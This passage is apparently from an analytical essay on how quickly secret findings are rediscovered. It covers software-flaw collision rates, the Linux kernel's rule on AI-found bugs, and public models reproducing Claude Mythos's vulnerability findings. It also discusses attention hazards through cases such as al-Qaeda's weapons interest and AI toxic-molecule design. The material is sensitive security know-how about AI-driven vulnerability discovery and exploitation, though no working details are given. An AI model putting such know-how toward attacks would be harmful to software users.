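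Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, got a much lower figure in the same year. They studied a private collection of just over 200 zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. CyberScoop reports that they estimated a 5.7% chance per year that someone else would find and disclose a given flaw.

If p is the chance of rediscovery within a year, the rate λ in the embargo model is −ln(1 − p). The half-life is ln 2 divided by λ, the time by which there is an even chance that someone else has found the flaw.

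| Flaws in | Number studied | Rediscovered within a year | λ per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 207 | 5.7% | 0.06 | 12 years |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% | 0.11 | 6 years |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% | 0.25 | 2.8 years |

These are totals for everyone who was looking, and even at the Android rate a one-year embargo would hold for an expected 0.89 years.

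The table leaves out OpenSSL, where only two of 57 flaws had duplicates. Someone affiliated with the project told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may patch a flaw within seven days, which leaves others little time to report it. OpenSSL's records were also incomplete. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one of them.

The same problem affects the other three programs. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so recorded duplicates stop increasing even if attackers keep finding it. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a duplicate within a month and 10.2% within a year. If the first month's pace had continued, λ would have been about 0.86 and the half-life about ten months instead of six years. Some of the slowdown is probably real, since people find the easy flaws first, but we can't tell from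 the records how much.

Other problems make the rates look too high. Some of the searchers may not have been independent, because a well-known researcher who publishes several flaws in one program shows others where to look. The first version of the study also included duplicates that came from the same person or from Google's automatic testing software. Removing these lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each. Herr and colleagues still counted a flaw if both Google's software and an outsider had found it, reasoning that malicious searchers are likely to use widely available tools too.

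RAND's rate is lower partly because it counts only discoveries that were made public. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the collision rate as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. If a criminal found one of the flaws in RAND's collection and kept quiet, that would not count, so the rate is a lower bound on how often others found the flaws. The kinds of flaws also differed, since RAND thought its collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold, while the browser and Android records include anything serious that anyone reported.

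Some of the difference may come from how hard the flaws were to find. Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with freelance flaw-hunters, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had duplicates 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two severity levels. But it is hard to predict how long a particular flaw will stay secret. The flaws RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average, The Intercept (2017) reports, but about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. Ablon and Bogart found no link between how long a flaw lasted and either its severity or how widely people used the program.

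### Duplicate reports in 2026

Many more people can search for flaws now that AI models can do much of the work. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed that developers of the Linux kernel treat any security bug found with AI as public. He argued that a bug isn't secret if somebody can find it with ordinary AI tools.

Willy Tarreau, a long-time kernel maintainer, replied to Torvalds's proposal in the email thread *Documentation* that this was "only 99.9% true" (Tarreau, 2026). He had used such tools to find bugs that people had missed without them. In his experience, the results depended a lot on how the person used the tool, and even more on luck. But he had also seen up to three reports of the same issue arrive within two days. He wanted to allow for people who were fairly confident that nobody had repeated their work, though he admitted that most reporters already thought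 they had done something exceptional.

The developers adopted a stricter rule. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who used AI to help find a bug to treat it as public, even if they have good reason to believe it isn't. The stated reason is that several researchers regularly find the same bugs at once, often on the same day. Reporters must not post a reproducer, the code or instructions that trigger the bug. They should say that they have one and let the maintainers ask for it privately. The rule thus makes the claim public but holds back the most directly usable raw output. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another maintainer, had made the same distinction in the email thread after weeks of duplicate reports.

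This was a fairly small change. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation already allowed public reports of bugs that were trivial to discover, for example with a scanning tool anyone could run. The new rule puts AI tools in the same category.

The maintainers also had another reason to want the rule, which makes it weaker evidence about rediscovery. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* reports that the private security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in two years. Reporters couldn't see what others had sent to the list, so maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates. Torvalds acknowledged that the state of his inbox might have influenced him. Neither he nor Tarreau gave the share of AI-found bugs that had duplicates, which is the figure needed for a comparison with the 2017 studies.

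Other developers reported the same pattern. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that several independent groups using language models had sent Red Hat, a Linux company, the same still-embargoed issues. ROI AI, a firm that reports flaws it finds with AI, disagreed. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. A dozen reports are too few to settle much. If one in ten such flaws had also been reported by someone else, twelve reports would include no duplicates about 28% of the time.

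*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) draws the broadest conclusion. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, taught new team members to reply promptly to anyone who reported a flaw, because the reporter was giving them a rare insight and keeping it confidential until they could fix it. He now thinks that both the insight and the confidentiality are less valuable, since maintainers and attackers can run the same models. The hard part is working out which of a model's many reports are real, and he expects attackers to have the same difficulty. He concedes that not everyone can run the best models yet, but expects open models to catch up within one to three months, which is faster than the four to seven months AISI measured for cybersecurity.

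In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let people buy things from an online store without paying. The company that received his report told him he was the eleventh person to report the flaw in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If the ten reports after the first arrived at a steady rate, that is about 87 a year, or a half-life of three days. Anand asked how many other people had found the flaw without reporting it.

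But Anand told this story because it was extreme. Years before these AI tools existed, Herr and colleagues found a flaw with 11 duplicate reports, so a flaw with ten doesn't by itself show that anything has changed. A rise in the share of flaws with duplicates would be better evidence.

In May, an embargo on a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag failed. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, had agreed with the companies and projects that distribute Linux to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. The Decoder reports that third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

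This is good evidence that an embargo can fail, but weaker evidence of independent rediscovery. Another team had published a serious Linux flaw called Copy Fail about a week earlier, which gave others a reason to look for similar ones. Kim had also submitted patches in public before the embargo began, which may have given the third parties a clue to where this flaw was.

### Three models and 121 issues

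Valsorda's argument works best if different people's models find roughly the same flaws. Echo, a software security company, tested this in November 2026 by giving the same code to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3. The code came from two Java libraries and a JavaScript package, and all three models used the same Echo-built scaffold. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that 100 of the 121 issues were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

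The models first produced 446 findings. Echo cut these to 121 by removing repeats, false positives, behaviour the projects had documented and issues an attacker couldn't reach, according to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. Many of the 121 may still not be real flaws. Echo used an automated test to try to demonstrate 55 findings rated high or critical, and 42 passed. Some of the 42 may be the same flaw found by different models. Echo didn't test the findings rated medium or low, and the projects' maintainers hadn't confirmed any of the results.

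Echo ran each model only once, so some of the disagreement may be chance. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 known flaws, and PentesterLab (2026) reports that for most models, the three runs combined found substantially more of the flaws than a single run. If one run of a model misses flaws that its next run finds, two people using the same model will also get different results.

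Models can also find the same flaw but assess it differently. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GLM-5.3 gave one issue the top severity rating and Mythos rated it one level lower, but GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as already described in the project's documentation. Echo's test rated it low. Someone relying on GPT-5.6 Sol could have discarded the issue after the model found it, so finding a flaw and recognising it need separate counts.

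A smaller comparison by SRLabs also found little overlap. Only two of 53 categories of flaw appeared in the results of all four models it tried. But SRLabs compared categories rather than confirmed flaws, and one model had searched only one of the two programs.

How many issues did all three of Echo's models miss? Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a few surveys. If most species turn up in only one survey, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. Suppose there are N issues and each model has the same chance q of finding any one of them. The expected numbers are then:

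- 3Nq(1 − q)² issues that one model finds
- 3Nq²(1 − q) issues that two models find
- N(1 − q)³ issues that no model finds

The last number equals the square of the first divided by three times the second. With 100 and 20, that is 100²/60, or about 167 missed issues. The usual way to write this is the estimator of the statistician Anne Chao, which for three searches gives

121 + (2/3) × (100²/40) ≈ 288.

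On these assumptions q is one in six. That predicts 1.3 issues found by all three models, close to the one that Echo saw.

The estimate of 288 is only illustrative. Some issues are surely easier to find than others, which tends to make the formula's total too low. False alarms push the total up, because one model's mistake is less likely than a real issue to appear in another model's results. If half of the 100 single-model issues were false and the rest were real, the estimate would drop from 288 to 113. The three models also don't sample the code's issues at random, since their training may lead them to miss the same things.

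Low overlap can mean that there are many flaws or that each one is hard to find. Ablon, Herr and colleagues point out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that both weaken the case for disclosing a flaw. If there are many, fixing one gives only modest protection, because an attacker can use another. If each is hard to find, others are unlikely to rediscover a secret one. They add that even a small chance of rediscovery may be too risky. Low overlap is also a problem for defenders who check their code with a single model, since an attacker with a different model may find a flaw that theirs missed.

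### How both results can be true

The Linux maintainers saw reports from many searchers, while Echo compared three searches. Even if one searcher is unlikely to find a flaw that another has found, it can be likely that someone in a large group will. If q, the chance that one further search finds a given flaw, is one in six, the chance that at least one of ten further searches finds it is 84%.

| Chance that each search finds the flaw | 10 other searches | 100 other searches | 1,000 other searches |
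|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 84% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An obvious flaw in a popular program belongs near the top right of this table. Many people search the Linux kernel for flaws, often with the same few models, and the flaw in Anand's online store seems to have been easy to spot. An obscure flaw in a little-used library belongs near the bottom left, and it may stay there for years. Most programs probably have a few flaws that many people find and many more that hardly anyone finds.

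The table assumes that searches are independent. People who use the same model with similar instructions will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so actual duplicates should be more concentrated than the table shows. Ablon and Bogart did not find that flaws in widely used programs had shorter lives, which is some evidence against the role I've given to popularity. But their collection was small and consisted of flaws that skilled specialists had chosen to keep.

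Maintainers also see duplicates more often than a count of flaws would suggest. If 90 flaws have one report each and another ten have ten reports each, only 10% of the flaws have duplicates, but 90 of the 190 reports, nearly half, repeat an earlier one.

### From flaws to capability findings

A model's ability to find serious flaws should be much easier to rediscover than any one flaw. All three of Echo's models found serious issues that passed its test. Three people who each ran one of those models would have found almost entirely different flaws, but all would have learned that their model could find serious flaws in widely used software. If a program has 50 flaws and a search has an independent one-in-six chance of finding each flaw, the chance that it finds none is about 0.01%.

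The same is true of Model K. Two groups who write their own train timetables will have no journeys in common, but both can find that the model plans journeys well. So testers who withhold the main claim may keep it secret for only a few weeks, even when the specific outputs behind it would have stayed secret for years. This is a reason to decide separately whether to withhold the claim and whether to withhold the outputs, as the Linux developers did with bugs and reproducers.

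Thousands of people test whether Model K can find flaws in software, some without meaning to, but hardly anyone may test whether it can do one unusual task, and only with an elaborate scaffold. The narrower claim is more like an obscure flaw, and the number of people who use the model is a poor guide to how many will try the task.

The rates in the 2017 table shouldn't be applied directly to capability findings. A software flaw stops being useful once everyone has installed the patch, but a capability stays in an open-weight model, so people can keep rediscovering it for as long as they use the model. There is also no equivalent of a vendor's records of duplicate reports, because someone who finds that a model can help with a crime has nobody to report it to, and has no reason to report it if they plan to commit the crime.

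Testers could roughly estimate the chance that a team finds a result by giving several teams the same model and a broad question, then counting how many reach the result within a few weeks. The teams would have to start without knowing the result, unlike the people who repeated Claude Mythos's published results. That chance corresponds to one row of the table above. Testers would still have to guess the column, because they can't count how many outsiders are looking.

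## How much a published result shortens the search

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, and described several serious software flaws the model had found. Within ten days, three security companies had looked for the same flaws with models anyone could use, and two reported success. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* treated those two tests as evidence against the idea that only Mythos could find such flaws.

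But all three companies knew what they were looking for, so their work was reproduction. The rate λ in the embargo model is the rate of rediscovery, meaning reaching a finding without having been told about it. A successful reproduction therefore doesn't give a direct estimate of λ.

### How Anthropic found the flaws

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. They started each copy of the model on a different file, taking first the files the model had ranked as most promising. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

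Others used two of the flaws as test cases. One, which Carlini and colleagues call relatively simple, had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. Mythos found it after several hours of scanning hundreds of files. The other, which they call quite subtle, had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. They ran their scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

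A good hint could have made the search cheaper, but probably by less than the factor of 400 that comes from dividing $20,000 by $50. That figure assumes that one run on the right file would have been enough. The other runs also produced several dozen more findings, so someone who would be happy with any flaw in OpenBSD would have saved much less than someone who wanted this one.

### The same flaws with public models

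AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, gave its models the most help. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes a test of eight small or cheap models. AISLE gave each model only the function (a named block of code) that contained the FreeBSD flaw, and explained what the function did and which of its inputs came from the network. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight spotted the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of the open-weight model that OpenAI had tested for worst-case risks.

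The same eight models earned grades from A+ to F on the OpenBSD flaw, and only gpt-oss-120b recovered the full explanation. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw correctly, declared the OpenBSD code robust. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, points out that AISLE's OpenBSD prompt also told the models which kind of arithmetic to think about, which was a large part of the answer.

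A reader then tried the repaired FreeBSD function on gpt-oss-20b, which still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated the test with more models, and they wrongly called the repaired code vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. A warning that appears for both broken and repaired code doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The model's explanation can still help someone who already knows that the function is broken, but anyone searching a whole operating system would have to check many false alarms.

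Fort accepts that this test gives an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search. In his follow-up, *System Over Model*, he describes a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model and then has the model recheck its own findings several times. AISLE gave it the 1,653-line FreeBSD file without saying which function contained the flaw. Across six models, the scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in 1 of 18.

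AISLE then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. The team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising and reported several new bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer has confirmed. This work and a scan of OpenBSD together cost less than $100 in model fees. Fort doesn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw from Anthropic's announcement. The new bugs are better evidence for his view than the old one, because nobody could have told AISLE where they were.

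In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, an outsider, ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. The first model accepted 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect, and the second accepted 21. Neither list included the famous flaw. But when clearbluejar went back to the file containing it, the first model found the flaw in all 17 runs, and the second kept it in 11 of 14 repeated checks.

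Clearbluejar, who sells training in this kind of work, concludes that people should always run a test twice. That is good advice, but clearbluejar also knew that there was a flaw to find and which file to rerun. Someone without that knowledge would have had 51 findings to check and no particular reason to think the scanner had missed anything. An extra step, in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw, later cut the two lists to five and four findings.

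Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) used stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in opencode, an open-source coding agent. The testers chose the file, the model divided it into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and the testers didn't tell the agents which one mattered.

Each model had three runs on each target. Both found the FreeBSD flaw every time, as well as a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. Both models made only partial progress on two other targets, FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

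Scanning a file cost less than $30, which is cheap if you know which file to scan. But scanning 500 files at $30 each would cost $15,000, not far from what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. Vidoc Security also doesn't say how many false alarms the other 41 chunks produced, so it's hard to know how much checking a real search would have needed.

### What the location is worth

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) is the most useful of these tests for measuring how much a hint helps. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran five models eight times each on the whole file, then eight times each on only the function that contained the flaw. The table shows the number of runs on the FreeBSD flaw in which the model ranked the right function first and explained at least part of what was wrong with it.

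| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The difference between the columns shows how much knowing the location helps. GPT-5.4 succeeded in a quarter of its runs on the whole file, so a searcher would need about four runs on average for one success. In the other six runs it pointed to something else, so the searcher would also have to work out which answer was right. With the function alone, one run was enough. Eight runs is a small sample, but if the location made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-5.4's would appear less than 1% of the time.

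Partial explanations matter here because a model that sees only one function can hardly name a different one. Gemini named the right function in all eight runs but never explained the flaw, so it gets no credit in the table. Opus 4.6 scored zero on the whole file, although it did reach the right function in seven runs after first naming a different bug. The DeepSeek figure is uncertain because Semgrep's totals show two successes and its run-by-run results show three.

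*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that the models still mostly failed when given the function, and Semgrep concludes in its summary that none found the flaw reliably. The run-by-run results don't support this for FreeBSD, where 25 of the 40 runs on the function explained part of the flaw and two models did so every time.

Semgrep's comparison also leaves out most of the search. Its harder test starts with the right file, which Mythos had to find among hundreds. So the table measures only how much it helps to narrow the search from the file to the function.

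Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc Security's. Both companies had given it the right file. The most likely explanation is that Vidoc Security's agents looked at one chunk at a time, so one of them was bound to reach the right function. A searcher who doesn't know the flaw's location can therefore find it by examining every part of the file separately, although this takes more runs and probably produces more false alarms.

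### Conclusions that suited each company

Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model, and later wrote that Mythos was not significantly better at finding flaws than much cheaper models. Vidoc Security concluded that public models can already get much the same results and that the hard part is checking and prioritising those results. Semgrep concluded almost the opposite, that discovery is "orders of magnitude harder than verification", but its test doesn't measure a gap that large.

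All of these conclusions suit the companies that reached them. AISLE sells a system that works with many models, and Vidoc Security's post ends by recommending the company's own product. Semgrep found that models did better when ordinary software first picked out promising code, which is close to what it sells. Anthropic has an interest too, since it sells access to Mythos. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic didn't reveal how often Mythos wrongly flagged code as vulnerable. He apparently advises AISLE, but he is right that nobody can properly compare Mythos with the cheaper models without this number.

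The three companies also tested only part of what Anthropic had claimed. At launch, Anthropic described a leap both in finding flaws and in exploiting them, or turning them into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues had written a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. When they gave the model flaws it had found in Firefox, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. AISLE asked its models to reason about exploitation but didn't test their answers, and neither of the other companies tried to build an exploit.

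Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds clear public evidence that Mythos was ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, and estimates the lead at about seven months. It finds the evidence less clear on how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Companies with access reported many more of them, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so the companies may just have searched harder.

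### A ladder of hints

The help the companies had can be sorted into levels, each adding something to the one before. The same levels apply to capability findings.

| What the searcher learns | In the railway test |
|---|---|
| That something is possible | A model has beaten experts at a task people thought too hard for it |
| In which domain | The task is planning long train journeys |
| With which model | Model K did it |
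| Where to look | Most of its failures involve trains that run past midnight |
| How it was done | The instructions, the lookup tool and the five attempts |

The headline claim usually gives away the first three rungs, and the elicitation method gives away the other two.

Knowing that something is possible mainly stops people from giving up. Suppose a searcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can do a task and that, if it can, each attempt has a 5% chance of success. After twenty failures, the searcher should think there is only about a 4% chance that the model can do it, and about a 1 in 500 chance that the next attempt will succeed. Someone who has read that the model can do it would still give the next attempt a 1 in 20 chance, so they have much more reason to continue, even though they know nothing about the method.

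Knowing the domain can help weaker models a lot. In *BountyBench* (2025), only two of eight agents given no information found flaws at a rate clearly above zero. All eight did when the testers gave them the type of flaw and the title of the original report. *CyberGym* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of known flaws without a description. Both results are from older models, which probably needed the help more than current ones do.

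Knowing which model can do a task saves the time of testing the others. If only one of eight models can do it, as with the full OpenBSD explanation in AISLE's test, a searcher who tries them in random order will test 4.5 models on average, including the right one. The saving is modest if each trial is quick, but large if each model needs weeks of elicitation.

Knowing the location usually saves the most work when there is a lot of material to search. Imagine a program with 1,000 files of 40 functions each. Using a model to examine a function costs 10 cents, and 2% of harmless functions cause a false alarm that takes an expert an hour to check. Searching everything costs $4,000 and requires about 800 hours of checking. A searcher who knows the right file pays $4 and needs less than an hour of checking. The expert's time is the greater saving, and comparisons of model prices don't include it.

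*HoF-Bench* (2026), a test that AISLE built from 95 flaws its own system had found, gives small models the same starting point, the right file but no description of the flaw. They find up to 65 of the 95. However, the flaws were already public, so a model may have read about some of them in training and may be reproducing those findings, even though the prompt doesn't describe them.

A hint helps when it supplies what the searcher was missing, so more help doesn't always produce more success. In the web attacks in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), GPT-5.5's success rate on a single attempt rose from 19% to 36% when it was given the vulnerable web addresses. Across all the agents, this hint raised the best success rate in three attempts by 12 percentage points, and details of the flaw added only three more. In tasks that began inside a network, a map of the network added nothing, but details of the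 flaws added 13 points.

A software patch reveals more than most published results because it shows exactly what the developers changed. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches. The model triggered 14 of the flaws they fixed, 13 of them within 40 minutes, and built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. The researchers contrast this with a 2020 analysis of 25 published flaws, in which 16 took a month or more to exploit.

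Once a searcher has the patch, a written description may add few successes, though it can save time and money. *CyberBinGym* (2026) describes a case in which a description cut one agent's search from 10.7 hours and $56.30 to 2.6 hours and $9.39. Over 50 tasks, that agent's successes on the easier of two measures rose only from 32 to 35 with a description, and another agent's fell from 45 to 43.

Defenders use the same hints. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) found that AI agents made better repairs in three of five test environments when told where the flaw was. Withholding the location from everyone would therefore slow some repairs as well as some attacks.

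### Success with hints and the value of secrecy

Reproducing a finding a week after publication doesn't show that keeping it secret would have achieved nothing. Without the publication, outsiders might have found the flaw within a month, or they might have needed ten years. If public models nearly always find the flaw once they are given the right function, they will succeed in both cases, so their success gives no reason to believe one over the other.

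Failure with hints is more informative. GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc Security's runs even though it had the right file. It would probably have done no better searching the entire operating system with the same set-up. Outsiders might still rediscover the flaw with another model or a better scaffold, since Opus 4.6 succeeded and better scaffolds might help GPT-5.4.

The reproductions don't show that secrecy was useful, either. AISLE's new FreeBSD bugs suggest that others could soon have learned that cheap models find serious flaws, though not which flaws Mythos had found.

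Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because they were still unpatched. For some of them, it published a hash, a short code computed from the unpublished report. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but once the report is public, anyone can check that the two match. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw.

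These hashes allow a fairer test of rediscovery than any of the three companies ran. For each hash, somebody could check whether anyone else reported the flaw before Anthropic released the details. During that time, outsiders knew that a model had found serious flaws, and sometimes which program they were in, but not where to look. Like RAND's rate, the count would miss attackers who kept quiet. It would also include people who started searching because of Anthropic's announcement, so it would measure how fast outsiders find a flaw using only the information on the lower rungs of the ladder. They might have taken longer if Anthropic had announced nothing.

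## When publicity itself raises the risk

The companies that repeated the Mythos results already wanted to find software flaws. But many people who could misuse a capability have never thought of trying, and a published finding can give them the idea. Bostrom lists this as an attention hazard. He reasons that someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to do it and faces a "vast search task" in finding the best. A publication that picks out the best few spares them much of that search, even if every fact in it came from a library.

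The embargo model doesn't show this step separately, because its rate λ combines the chance that adversaries look for a finding with the chance that they succeed. Suppose 200 groups could look for a way to misuse a model, 2% of them think of trying each year, and one in ten attempts succeeds. That makes 0.4 successes a year, so the secret's expected life during a one-year embargo is 0.82 years. If news stories about the general danger raise the share that try from 2% to 10%, the expected life drops to 0.43 years, even though the task is no easier. But if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the expected life is still about 0.99 years after the same news stories. Publicity therefore does the most damage when many groups could succeed but few have thought of trying.

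### Zawahiri's message of April 1999

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about chemical and biological weapons. He said that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly warning how simple they were to make.

The quotation comes from Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal*, who bought two computers in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001. He and Andrew Higgins reported on the files that December, and his 2004 article in the *Atlantic Monthly* quotes the message, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Only the seller's word links the computers to Atif's office, but letters to Zawahiri found near Kandahar also describe the weapons programme.

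The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests that the "enemy" may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Osama bin Laden had also called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, so American warnings may have directed an interest that already existed. If Tenet was right, the publicity that mattered was news of an actual attack, which officials could not have kept secret.

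The programme began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, but it failed. Its first scientist couldn't get the materials he needed, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the invasion began. Zawahiri had written that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, but al-Qaeda never found one who could do the job. Publicity may have given the group the idea, but it didn't provide the skill to carry it out, so an AI model that could do part of a specialist's work would make the same publicity more dangerous.

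### Toxic molecules and a classroom exercise

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Urbina worked for a small American company that used an AI model to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how its technology could be misused. The researchers wrote that they had never considered this before. To find out how the model could be misused, they steered it towards toxic molecules instead of away from them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

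The paper gave the general idea, how long the work took and how many molecules were designed, but it left out the new designs and the full details needed to repeat the work. The researchers made none of the molecules. They published to alert other chemists who had overlooked the risk, and they proposed ethics training and tighter control over who could use such models. They admitted that erasing the designs would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them.

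Sceptics replied that predictions of toxicity can be wrong, that somebody would still have to make the molecules, and that existing nerve agents are already deadly enough. These are good reasons to think the listed molecules added little danger. But they don't address the attention hazard, because readers also learned from the paper that a common kind of research tool could be used this way. If the people who built the tool hadn't thought of it, plenty of others probably hadn't either.

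The second case involved tools that almost anyone could use. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), Emily Soice and colleagues described an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned public chatbots. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and advised on several of the steps towards obtaining them. The paper summarised this advice without giving instructions a reader could follow. It argued for having outsiders test AI models before release, removing harmful material from their training data, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

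Critics objected that no group of students had done the same exercise with only a search engine. Without that comparison, the exercise couldn't measure uplift, since the students might have found the same material online. If the material was already online, the main thing the paper could add for a malicious reader was the suggestion that a chatbot was a good place to ask. I doubt this added much in 2023, when millions of people were already asking chatbots about everything. Urbina's idea was less obvious, but fewer people had the skill to use it.

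Nobody seems to have publicly linked an attack to either paper. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who got the idea from a paper would have no reason to say so.

### What attackers do with published flaws

Software flaws provide much better data on whether publication leads to use. Each published flaw normally gets an entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue, and security companies record when they first see attackers exploit the flaw.

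In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. His company, VulnCheck, had confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. Across all flaws, the number newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published. At that ratio, about 15 of the AI-found flaws would have been exploited, so attackers were no more likely to exploit these flaws than others. Of the 126 published flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic's findings, attackers had exploited one.

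Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. VulnCheck's rate is much higher, partly because the two organizations keep different records. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, while Google counted 141 in eight months.

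| Measure | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.5 | 18 |
| Of these, exploited as zero-days (Google) | 8 | 11 |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days | 80 days |
| Exploited flaws under attack by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 29% | 23% |

The monthly totals are from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). If we subtract the zero-days, the remaining flaws, which were already public when attackers used them, rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google thinks AI tools may be helping attackers turn patches and announcements into working attacks. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. Google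 calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

However, publishing more flaws hasn't produced a matching increase in attacks. VulnCheck found about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in earlier periods, although the number published had risen by 45% in six months. Attackers seem to have limited time, so one more published flaw may get little attention. Garrity warns that evidence of attacks often appears months or years later, so the figures for recent flaws will rise.

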